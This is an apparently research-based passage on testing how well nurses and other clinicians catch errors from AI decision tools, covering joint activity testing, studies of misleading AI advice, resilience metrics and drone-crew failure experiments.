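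Asking overseers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for measuring it. The same commentary cites a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. The study measured speed, not how well they caught errors, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own work with AI. To show that its oversight works, a hospital has to give nurses cases that the tool gets wrong, without telling them which ones, and count how many they decide correctly.

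## Running a joint test across easy, hard and misleading cases

A joint test gives people some cases with the AI tool and some without it, and counts their correct decisions separately for cases the tool handles well, moderately well and badly. The main procedure is Joint Activity Testing, which engineers at Ohio State University have developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain that it evaluates people and machine together as the challenge increases. By October 2021, their laboratory had used it in four domains, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*.

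### From a graded challenge to a curve

The tester first chooses a challenge that comes in degrees. On the invented ward, this could be the number of patients each nurse has, the number of missing readings, or the error in the tool's risk score. If the score runs from 0 to 100, the error is 100 minus the score for a patient who went on to need intensive care, and the score itself for a patient who didn't. For example, a patient who needed intensive care has an error of 10 if her score was 90, and 80 if it was 20. The tester has to grade the cases before anyone attempts them, because ranking them afterwards by how many nurses got them wrong would produce a falling curve whatever the tool did.

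The next step is to build cases at every level of challenge. The model test already provides real patients and their scores, including the 39 patients on beta-blockers whom the model missed. The set needs false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a nurse who worried about everybody would seem good at catching errors. Each level of error also needs some patients whom nurses find easy to judge and some whom they find hard. If all the badly scored patients were hard to judge, the curve would fall even for nurses who ignored the tool. When a score is wrong, the screen must also show something that contradicts it, because otherwise nurses could only guess that it was wrong.

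Testers who write their own wrong answers should have someone else check them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ChatGPT drafted fictional patients and recommendations, the researchers compared the diagnoses with a textbook, and a physician confirmed that each recommendation was right or wrong as intended. A second, independent physician would be a sensible addition, since experts sometimes disagree about what counts as wrong.

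Nurses then judge the cases, some with the tool and some without. The table gives invented results for one model on two screens. Screen A shows the score as a large coloured bar, while screen B shows it in small type beside the latest readings and how old each reading is.

| Error in the score | Share of patients | Right decisions, nurses alone | With screen A | With screen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
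| 10 | 70% | 82% | 97% | 93% |
| 30 | 15% | 80% | 94% | 91% |
| 50 | 8% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| 70 | 4% | 79% | 55% | 74% |
| 90 | 3% | 80% | 30% | 66% |

The curves for both screens, on a graph of right decisions against error, start above the line for nurses alone and end below it. Screen A crosses that line at an error of about 52 and screen B at about 58, so the tool begins to do harm at nearly the same point on both. But performance falls much faster with screen A, dropping 54 points as the error rises from 50 to 90, compared with 18 points with screen B.

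An average would hide this. Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 91.8% correct decisions with screen A, 90.4% with screen B and 81.4% for nurses alone, so a hospital that looked only at the average would buy screen A. Among 1,000 patients, nurses would make about 82 wrong decisions with screen A and 96 with screen B. But among the 70 patients with the worst scores, they would make 39 with screen A and 21 with screen B. The better choice depends on how much harm those errors do, which the average doesn't measure.

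Measuring only accuracy can also make a team seem more reliable than it is. Nurses may keep getting harder cases right by spending four minutes on each instead of one, which on a real ward would leave other patients unwatched. The tester should therefore also record and plot the time each decision takes. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes Joint Performance Graphs, which show how a team balances efficiency against accuracy as difficulty increases.

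### How far to trust the curve beyond the tested cases

In 2020, Morey, Rayo and three colleagues published a way of analysing such graphs, which they called extensibility plots. The name refers to graceful extensibility, which appears as a gently falling curve, whereas a brittle team's curve drops suddenly. Morey and Rayo hope testers can use the method to anticipate how a team will respond to situations outside the test.

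Extrapolating beyond the tested errors can give badly wrong predictions. Suppose the tester had stopped at an error of 50 on screen A, with results of 97%, 94% and 84%. The best-fitting straight line predicts 72% at an error of 90. A parabola through the same three points predicts 43%, but the nurses in the example got 30%.

The theory behind the method is another reason for caution. As *Expect the Unexpected* summarises it, a unit close to saturation, with few ways left to respond, performs differently from one that is far from it. If that is right, a curve measured only on comfortable cases may show no sign that performance will collapse as the unit nears saturation.

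Ohio State University nevertheless lists predictions beyond the test conditions among the method's benefits, including the discovery of brittleness in rare but critical scenarios. That list promotes the method to industry and doesn't include any record of predictions checked against later results. A hospital can check for itself by holding back the hardest cases, predicting their results from the easier levels, and then testing those cases. If the prediction is out by 20 points, the hospital has no reason to extend the curve any further. If it is accurate, the hospital can reasonably extend the curve a little way along the same challenge. It still can't apply the curve to a different challenge, because how nurses respond to wrong risk scores doesn't show how they would cope if the screen went blank.

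### The 2025 nursing study

Most of the laboratory's projects had 20 to 30 participants. The 2025 study by Morey, Rayo and Woods had 462, made up of 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). High ratings for emergencies and low ratings for other patients counted as good performance.

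The researchers compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, annotations marking the relevant data, and both together. In every condition, participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Testing all four let the researchers separate the effect of the prediction from that of the annotations.

In their AI Frontiers article, the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions but weaker, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. This is disappointing for designers who hope that showing the evidence will protect people from a wrong conclusion.

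According to the caption of the article's chart, the percentages are changes in concern relative to how well participants told emergencies from other patients without AI. They are not changes in the share of right decisions. Suppose (with invented ratings) that participants without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients. On the most natural reading, the percentages are fractions of this 3-point gap. An improvement of 60% then moves the rating 1.8 points in the right direction, so an emergency gets 8.8 instead of 7. A deterioration of 100% moves it 3 points in the wrong direction, so the emergency gets 4, the rating that participants would normally give to a patient who is in no danger. At 120%, it gets 3.4.

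A figure above 100% therefore means that participants were, on average, less worried about an emergency than they would normally be about an ordinary patient, or the reverse. It doesn't mean that every participant was wrong. Some of the difference between the gains and the losses may also come from the scale, because a rating that starts at 7 can rise by only 3 points but fall by more than twice as much.

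This harm extended to cases the participants could judge well, which is the most important finding for a hospital. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom participants without AI handled easily, so the two seemed to have complementary strengths. But when participants saw misleading predictions for those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The researchers' further analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that neither lack of effort nor consciously leaving the work to the AI explained the results.

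The comparison with people who had no AI makes this strong evidence that a prediction can mislead students who would have judged the patient well on their own. It is much weaker evidence about experienced nurses. If 12 people each make one decision, the margin of error can be as large as 28 percentage points. Participants also rated their concern but did not have to act on it. Ten cases are a small sample of what can go wrong in intensive care.

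### Medical students and misleading explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with 37 students receiving no explanations, 37 receiving correct AI explanations and 37 receiving misleading ones. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that students got 21% right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence by about half a point on a three-point scale. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

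The control group's score is very low. Guessing would give 20% if each question had five options, as is usual in this examination. These students had almost nothing to check an explanation against.

More surprisingly, the correct explanations hardly helped. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers matched the option that the explanation supported, or about 64% of all answers. In the control group, those options made up about 20% of all answers. So the misleading explanations moved answers by some 44 points, and the correct ones by two. Students who follow explanations so readily should gain a lot from a good one. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to an answer, even though the researchers matched the two kinds for length and format. Until somebody rules this out, the trial is better evidence that misleading explanations do harm than that correct ones are useless.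 A tester can check for this in advance by showing people each explanation and asking which answer it supports.

The misleading questions also varied a great deal in how often they misled students. On the most persuasive ones, 82% of the students chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% in the control group. On the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%. A joint test with only two misleading cases could give a very good or a very bad result depending on which two the tester picked. It is safer to prepare eight or ten cases for each level of challenge and give different ones to different people.

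### A study in which doctors resisted wrong advice

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 skin conditions each from photographs, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 points with it. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points without an explanation, and by 21.1 points with one from a language model.

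The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Zewe's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that clinicians "caught AI errors", but the results support only a weaker claim. If physicians are right 11.5% of the time, their average accuracy can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but her accuracy for that patient stays at zero. To find out whether physicians catch the AI's errors, a tester has to count how often they write down its wrong answer.

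Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the public, because the task was the same. But one of its measures has the same weakness. People count as "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all of the two or so misleading cases wrong. Less skilled students would do so even more often, even if they never deferred to the AI.

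In the ward test, many of the misleading cases should therefore be ones that nurses usually get right by themselves. Otherwise, wrong advice can't lower their scores much, and they will look resilient even if they follow it.

### Who takes part, and what to compare them with

The participants should be people who will use the tool, including night staff and recent recruits. Testers can't yet predict one group's behavior from another group's results. Xu and colleagues found students more easily misled than physicians. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than radiography students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. The Ohio State researchers say in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

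To measure the tool's effect, the tester also needs nurses to judge the same cases without it. The tester can split 40 cases into two matched sets of 20. Half the nurses judge the first set with the tool and the second without it, and the other half do the reverse. The tester then has judgments of every case with and without the tool, but no nurse sees the same patient twice. Within each half, some nurses should start with the tool and some without it, in case they tire or improve as they go.

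A cheaper design asks each nurse for a judgement, shows her the tool's answer and asks again. But people also change their minds when they simply look twice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms before and after seeing the AI's output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. No group took a second look without the AI, so the researchers could not say how much of the rise in confidence the AI had caused.

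Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer may also protect them from bad advice. Among the physicians who received language-model explanations, the share whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, although the order made no difference to final accuracy. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' ability to catch errors depended on thinking for themselves first. The test should use the same order as the ward. If the tool's alarm sends a nurse to the bedside, a test in which she judges the patient before the alarm will probably give too good a result.

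### Getting enough errors without teaching distrust

If the tool errs on 5% of cases and each participant gets ten random cases, each has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no errors. Thirty participants would judge 300 cases, of which only about 15 would involve wrong advice. The tester could instead include three errors in every ten cases, which gives 90 decisions on wrong advice. The tester can then calculate the expected joint accuracy on the ward by weighting the results for right and wrong advice according to their real shares, 95% and 5%.

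Nurses may not treat a tool that is wrong three times in ten the same way as one that is wrong once in twenty, though the calculation assumes they do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that sometimes argued for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Announcing the right answer after every case therefore trains the participants, so testers should withhold all results until the end.

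Students in the first of these experiments got only 49% of the two-option questions right on their own, so they could hardly notice the AI's errors. Nurses will sometimes notice errors, and might then trust the next answer less. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at what people did after an AI recommendation contradicted something they were nearly sure of. On the next task, they adjusted their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this gap came from differences in which people and moments were being compared, and after the analysis accounted for these, only 0.7 percentage points remained, which could be chance. One noticed error may therefore do little harm to a test, but the same may not be true of three or four.

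A more cautious design matches the real error rate exactly. Each nurse judges 20 cases with the tool, which gets exactly one wrong, at a random position. Every nurse therefore meets one error, whereas 36% would meet none if the cases were drawn at random, and no earlier error can have put them on guard. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they gave each member of the public ten right answers and two wrong ones, close to the model's actual accuracy. The drawback is that each nurse provides only one decision on wrong advice. With 30 nurses, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 points, and halving that margin takes about 120 nurses.

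A hospital that can't spare 120 nurses will have to show each nurse several AI errors. It should then report responses to each nurse's first error separately from responses to later ones, and check whether nurses accept fewer correct answers after the first error than before it. If neither measure changes, the extra errors probably did not make nurses distrust the AI.

### Realism and time pressure

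People can perform worse under laboratory conditions than they would at work. The radiographers and students used personal devices, saw one image at a time and could not go back, and their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe the medical-student trial as an artificial test-taking scenario and suggest that the lack of supervision may explain some of the harm. A ward nurse who doubts the screen can walk to the bed or ask a colleague. The tester can allow for this by letting nurses "visit" a patient, which takes two minutes of their time and shows them what they would have seen at the bedside.

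People also perform better in a quiet test room than they would at work, because nobody interrupts them. The hospital therefore has to create realistic time pressure and measure its effect. It can take the workload from observed shifts and run comparable cases twice, for example with four patients per nurse and with eight. Workload then becomes a second graded challenge, and the tester can see whether the curve falls earlier when nurses are busy. A generous time limit doesn't create this pressure. Jones and colleagues allowed five minutes for each conversation, but in their first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. The tester also has to measure separately how long nurses take to recover after a failure.

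The tester should record what the nurses decide as well as what they notice, because asking nurses whether they spotted a mistake wouldn't tell the hospital whether they sent for the doctor. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. A low revision rate isn't always bad, since an expert whose own rating was already correct had no need to revise it.

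### How a harmful tool can pass

The invented tool described earlier is right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those on beta-blockers. If nurses again judge correctly 97% of the time when the tool is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, they judge 70.2% of the patients on beta-blockers correctly, compared with 80% unaided. A joint test ought to reveal that the tool makes nurses less accurate for these patients.

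If the tester averages over all patients, the result is 90.3%, ten points better than the nurses alone, and the hospital approves the tool for everyone.

If the tester reports results for patients on beta-blockers separately but tells the nurses beforehand to watch for planted errors, the nurses may well check more. Suppose they are right 95% of the time when the tool is right and 60% when it is wrong. Their joint accuracy for these patients is then 81%, just above the unaided 80%, and the tool passes again. After a few months of mostly good advice on the ward, the nurses check less carefully and joint accuracy falls to 70.2%.

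Nobody knows how large the effect of such a briefing is. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In their first experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on the question they were least sure about. A general warning clearly does not eliminate over-reliance, but the experiment had no unwarned group, so we can't tell how much the warning helped. The safest course is to tell nurses exactly what the hospital will tell staff when it introduces the tool. A hospital can also follow Jones and colleagues, who said in the consent form that the study involved some deception and explained everything afterwards.

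Finally, suppose the tester gives no special warning but uses students because the nurses are busy. The students get 60% right alone and respond to the tool as the nurses do. Their joint accuracy for patients on beta-blockers is also 70.2%, about ten points better than they do alone. The hospital concludes that the tool helps with these patients and gives it to nurses who would have done better without it.

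## Measuring what is lost and recovered when the AI fails

A joint test shows how often nurses decide correctly on single cases that the tool gets wrong. But a tool can also work well for months and then develop a lasting fault, perhaps because an update changed how it reads the blood results. Nurses who have come to rely on it may make a series of bad decisions before they notice. The harm depends on how far their performance falls and how soon it recovers, so the tester has to measure their performance from before the fault begins until well after.

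### Deepest loss and retained function

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a procedure called the Resilience Stress Test. The tester first names the function to protect. On the invented ward, this could be the share of deteriorating patients for whom a nurse calls a doctor in time. The tester then measures a baseline, makes the AI worse in a specified way, and keeps measuring long enough to see both the fall in performance and any recovery.

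Dividing each later score by the baseline gives p, the share of the baseline that people still achieve. Two numbers summarise how p changes over time:

- Deepest loss = 1 − the lowest value of p.
- Retained function = 1 − the average shortfall, where the shortfall is 1 − p when performance is below the baseline and zero when it isn't.

A report needs to include both retained function and deepest loss. A team that drops to half its baseline for one hour out of five and then recovers completely has a retained function of 90%. So does a team that stays at 90% of its baseline for all five hours. But the first team's deepest loss is 50% and the second's is 10%, a difference that could matter a great deal on a ward with bleeding patients.

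The choice of baseline changes both numbers. Suppose the nurses call a doctor in time for 80% of deteriorating patients without the tool and for 90% with it. One night the tool starts using day-old blood results, and in the next three hours their rate is 60%, 70% and then 80%.

| Baseline | Deepest loss | Retained function |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, with the tool working | 33% | 78% |
| 80%, without the tool | 25% | 88% |

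By the third hour the nurses are doing as well as they do alone. That is a full recovery by the second baseline, but by the first they still seem to be failing, though they lack only the tool's help. Liu allows either baseline, and a hospital should measure both. The higher one shows how much the hospital loses when the tool breaks, and the lower one shows whether a broken tool is worse than no tool.

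### Chess players whose adviser got worse

Liu tried the method on existing data from five studies with 1,074 participants in all. The AI's quality changed partway through only one of them, described in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI adviser. On each puzzle, a player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final move. For half the players, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other half had the bad adviser first.

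These are the results for the players whose adviser got worse:

| Puzzles | Good suggestions from the AI | Good final moves | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% | 29.9% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% | 47.1% |

The deepest loss is 1 − 0.299 = 0.701. Retained function is the average of 0.299 and 0.471, or 0.385, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.322 to 0.455.

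A player who accepted every suggestion would fall from 80% to 20%, retaining 25% of the original score. In the first five puzzles after the change, the players did barely better than that. They then gained 12 points, so they had begun to adapt, but only four of the 48 players whose baseline was high enough for an individual score returned to 90% of it in the last five puzzles.

The players' first moves, which they chose before seeing any suggestion, provide a check on whether the AI caused the fall. If the last ten puzzles had been harder, or the players had been tired, those moves would have become worse too. Liu found that the two groups' final moves changed very differently after puzzle 20, while the changes in their first moves showed no clear difference (p = 0.67). The trouble therefore arose after the players saw the suggestion. Any hospital that records nurses' first impressions can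 use the same check.

But the experiment had no group whose adviser stayed good throughout. The comparison group's adviser improved just as the other group's got worse, so the difference between the groups combines the damage from a failing adviser with the benefit of a recovering one. The baseline is also play with a good adviser, so a player who ignored the AI from puzzle 21 onwards would still show a loss because the good advice had stopped. The retained function of 0.385 therefore reflects both lost help and harm from bad advice, and is not the share of their own chess skill that the players kept.

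The players were also better placed to recover than most nurses would be. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that players learned after every final move whether it was advantageous, gained or lost five points, and were then asked how good they thought the AI was. A bad suggestion always left the player at a disadvantage, so the feedback exposed it at once. A nurse who follows bad advice may not learn the outcome until her next shift, if at all. Ten puzzles are also too few to show whether the players would have recovered fully, settled at a third of good moves, or gone on improving slowly.

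### Why one person's score is unreliable

The ratio is unreliable when the baseline is low. Suppose a player makes one good move in five after the change. If she made two good moves in ten beforehand, she retains 100% of her baseline, but if a lucky move brought that to three, she retains only 67%. Liu therefore excludes players with a baseline below 30% from the individual scores, which removes two of the 50. On a hard task, this rule could exclude most of the people a hospital wants to know about.

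Chance also lowers the score of people whom the failure did not affect, because the formula counts dips below the baseline but not rises above it. A player who makes a good move 70% of the time throughout, scored in two windows of five puzzles, will often get three or fewer right in a window. These dips lower her average retained function to about 88%, even if the tester knows her baseline exactly. The effect nearly disappears in a group average, because each of Liu's two windows contains 250 decisions from 50 players. But a ranking of individual nurses by retained function would mostly reflect chance.

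The remedy is a control group whose tool never gets worse. If the control group retains 88% by this formula and the group with the failing tool retains 60%, the failure accounts for 28 of the 40 points lost.

### Before and after a single piece of bad advice

In most joint tests, the AI's wrong answers are scattered among right ones, so there is no single moment of failure to track. Liu therefore uses only the cases on which the AI is wrong, and compares people's accuracy before and after they see its advice. In one study, 244 people without special training sorted works of art into periods. In another, 223 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Each person judged 24 cases, and the AI was wrong on five of them.

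| Study | Right before misleading advice | Right afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points |
| Dermatology | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |

The first column is essential because cases that fool an AI are often hard for people too. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) published the counts behind the dermatology result in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The doctors' final answers were right in 70% of the cases where the AI was right and 44% of those where it was wrong. Of this 27-point gap, 16 points existed before the doctors saw any advice, so misleading advice can't explain all of it.

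In Liu's study of trip planning, 258 participants worked on six versions of the task. Their final accuracy on misleading cases ranged from 21% to 72%, which made people seem easier to mislead on complex trips. But the accuracy of their first answers had varied in much the same way, and the misleading advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Once Liu allowed for the first answers, the differences between levels of complexity were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119). Most of the apparent effect came from the difficulty of the task itself, though complexity may still have some effect.

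The dermatology result has a weakness in its scoring. The doctors answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and the researchers counted any answer near the middle as wrong. A doctor who moved from 35 to 50 on a benign lesion was therefore counted as changing from right to wrong, although she had only become unsure. Of the 569 right first answers on misleading cases, 82 became wrong by this rule. Some of those changes may reflect doubt rather than acceptance of the AI's diagnosis, and a doctor in doubt might order a biopsy.

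### The two reliance ratios and the price of resisting advice

The change in accuracy doesn't show how people used the advice. Two ratios do, and each covers only cases where the person and the AI started out on opposite sides of the right answer:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people end up right, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which they stay right, out of those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

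These two ratios differ from the reliance rates in the formula for joint accuracy, which also include cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both. The dermatologists kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 86%. They corrected only 139 of the 1,384 wrong answers on which the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 10%. Liu's averages for the art study are 67% and 31%.

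The dermatologists rejected nine out of ten chances to correct a mistake, which the stress test alone does not measure. They look better than the art group on that test because bad advice reduced their accuracy less. Over all 5,352 decisions, the advice led to 133 more right answers where the AI was right and 79 fewer where it was wrong. The net gain was 54 right answers, or one percentage point, even though the AI was right about 79% of the time and the doctors alone were right 64% of the time.

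In the art study, the same people tended to resist good and bad advice alike. Those who did better on the five misleading cases tended to do worse on the 19 where the AI was right (rank correlation −0.42). The correlation was stronger for the change in accuracy after misleading advice (−0.61). These negative correlations are surprising because more skilled participants would normally do better on both kinds of case. The link was weaker among the dermatologists.

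A nurse who never looked at the screen would have perfect relative self-reliance and no loss from misleading advice. A hospital that rewarded those scores would teach its staff to ignore the AI. Liu therefore asks testers to report performance on both correct and misleading advice.

People who learn to judge their own performance better don't necessarily resist bad advice more selectively. In a logical-reasoning study with 249 participants, some received a tutorial meant to improve this judgement. Among those who had misjudged their performance at first, the average error in their self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Part of this improvement may be chance, since people selected for a large error tend to have a smaller one next time. Their accuracy under misleading advice hardly changed. Liu estimates the tutorial's effect at −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.9 to +6.0,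 so a useful gain of five points is still possible. But a hospital can't treat better self-assessment as evidence that people will make better decisions when the tool is wrong.

### Making an AI pilot fail in a drone crew

On a ward, one nurse may catch another's mistake, and individual scores don't measure this. Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman, Mustafa Demir, David Grimm and their colleagues have run the most developed experiments on how whole teams recover, using crews that fly a simulated drone. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes the three roles: a navigator who plans the route, a pilot who flies the drone, and a photographer who takes pictures of targets on the ground. They communicate only by text chat.

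In the experiments with planned failures, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was an AI. It was really a trained experimenter in another room, imitating an AI with a limited grasp of language. This let the researchers make the "AI" fail at a chosen moment and in exactly the same way for every crew. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, give the details of the failures, which include these:

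| Failure | What the crew faces | How to overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost display | The photographer's screen stops showing the target and the distance to it for five minutes | Ask the other two for the information |
| Failure to understand | The pilot keeps asking for information it already has | Notice the mistake and send the information again |
| Failure to anticipate | The pilot flies on before the photographer has a good picture | Notice and tell the pilot to go back |
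| Broken link | The photographer's messages no longer reach the pilot, who doesn't know it | Send them through the navigator |

In the first of two experiments, 22 crews flew ten 40-minute missions. The first mission had no failures and served as a baseline. Each later mission had two failures, and the last also ended with a simulated cyberattack. In the second experiment, 30 crews flew five missions and faced harder failures, including the broken link and a gradual loss of all the screens.

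The simplest measure is whether the crew gets a good picture of the target affected by the failure. A finer measure is an efficiency score for each target. It starts at 1,000 and falls with every second the crew spends near the target and with every bad or missed picture. Grimm and colleagues subtract the score on the affected target from the score on the next one to measure how much the crew recovers.

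This difference is hard to interpret by itself. In the researchers' example, a crew that struggled during a failure went from 622 to 935, a recovery of 313 points. A crew that coped well went from 938 to 974, a recovery of only 36. A crew that did badly on both targets would also have a small difference. The researchers therefore also classified crews by their usual pattern. They counted 29 as good on both targets, nine as poor and then good, and 19 as poor on both. These counts should be treated as approximate because they add up to 57, but only 52 crews took part. They still show why a hospital should report the level before, during and after a failure, not just the size of the recovery.

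### Timing how a crew reorganises

Grimm and colleagues also wanted to measure how crews adapted during a failure. Every second, the software recorded the state of up to 39 signals, such as who was sending a message, whether the drone was climbing, and which camera setting had changed. The researchers then measured how varied these combined states were within a moving two-minute window by calculating their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the window spent in state i. If nothing changes for two minutes, entropy is 0. If the crew divides the time equally among four states, it is 2, and if the crew enters a new state every second, it is 6.9.

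A burst of high entropy means the crew has changed how it works, which the researchers call reorganisation. They measure the time from the start of each failure to three points: when entropy first becomes unusually high, when it peaks, and when it is unusually high for the last time. They use the third as the recovery time.

In both experiments, crews reorganised more during failures than in routine flight, as expected. But high-performing and low-performing crews reorganised by similar amounts, which makes sense because entropy measures variety, not usefulness. The calculation used the times of messages but not their content, so four confused questions could count for as much as four good instructions.

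How quickly crews reorganised seemed to matter more than how much they reorganised. When the AI pilot failed in the first experiment, crews whose reorganisation started, peaked and ended sooner were more efficient at the affected target. The correlations were about −0.32 to −0.33 for signals from the drone, so speed accounted for about a tenth of the variation in efficiency. The researchers tested 192 correlations in that experiment and found 32 that were statistically significant, when about ten would be expected by chance. However, the start, peak and end times usually rose and fell together, so these are far fewer than 32 separate findings. When the displays failed, 13 of the 18 significant correlations with performance showed slower crews doing better, though all of these were weak.

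The recovery time also has a flaw. Grimm and colleagues define "unusually high" by comparing each moment with the rest of the same failure, so that every failure yields all three times. As a result, even a crew that carried on as normal gets a start, a peak and an end. A crew that gave up early could also get a short recovery time, because its activity would settle down quickly. On the ward, the tester should take the threshold from ordinary shifts and time the return of the protected function itself. Recovery could mean, for instance, that nurses are again calling doctors in time for 90% as many patients as before, and that this lasts for at least an hour.

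The crews' results depended on the pilot's behaviour as well as on the two people. In another of the group's experiments, Demir and colleagues compared ten crews with a real AI pilot, ten with an untrained human pilot, and ten with an expert who asked for information at the right moments. The crews with the expert overcame more of the unexpected problems than either other group. Crews with the AI pilot coordinated rigidly, partly because it had information about its own needs but not its teammates'. A poor recovery score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the staff were at fault.

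### Whether a planned failure can test resilience

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, which is about how systems respond to surprise, raises an objection to all these measurements. If a tester can script a failure to last seven minutes, it is a specified disturbance, and a team that copes has shown only that it is robust to that disturbance. Scoring teams this way may even do harm. If a hospital ranks wards by how fast they recover from a frozen screen, wards will practise for frozen screens, and may use up staff time that would have helped them in a real surprise.

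Those who measure resilience have a reasonable answer to part of this. The tester plans the failure, but the team doesn't know it is coming. Grimm and colleagues say their failures force crews to operate beyond the limits of their initial training, which is the situation the theory is about. This was most true of the early missions. In the first experiment, apart from the cyberattack at the end, each crew met 18 failures of only six types, so most of the failures were familiar by the second session.

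Grimm and colleagues accept that they did not set out to measure graceful extensibility directly. They suggest that the extra reorganisation during failures reflects it, but this argument is weak because poor crews reorganised as much as good ones. Liu claims less, defining resilience only relative to a named task, a named failure and a period of observation, so a person can be resilient in one task and vulnerable in another. This definition makes the score defensible, but Liu thereby concedes most of the objection, because the score does not measure how people cope with a failure that nobody tested.

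There is little evidence on whether planned failures predict anything else. In 2021, Lematta, Graham and colleagues reported on two three-person teams driving simulated combat vehicles in the game Minecraft. When one vehicle broke down, the teams took about equally long to recover. When one vehicle later lost most of its vision, one team took 278 seconds and the other 841. A tester who had seen only the breakdown would have rated the teams as equals. The researchers chose these two teams because they had responded so differently to the loss of vision, so the case shows that such differences can occur but not how common they are.

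Demir and colleagues report that as the ten missions went on, the drone crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the AI pilot's failures. Practice may have helped crews with the display failures but not with the pilot's. The mix of failures may also have contributed to the difference, since the pilot failed in the same way in each of the last three missions.

A hospital can find out how far its results generalise by testing several failures that have little in common, such as day-old blood results, a dead phone line and a tool that warns about every patient. It should keep at least one of them out of all training. If the wards that recover fastest from one failure also recover fastest from the others, that is some reason to expect them to cope with a new one. If the order changes each time, the tests measure separate skills. This comparison needs a fair number of wards or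 teams, because with only three, the same one would come first in all three tests one time in nine by chance.

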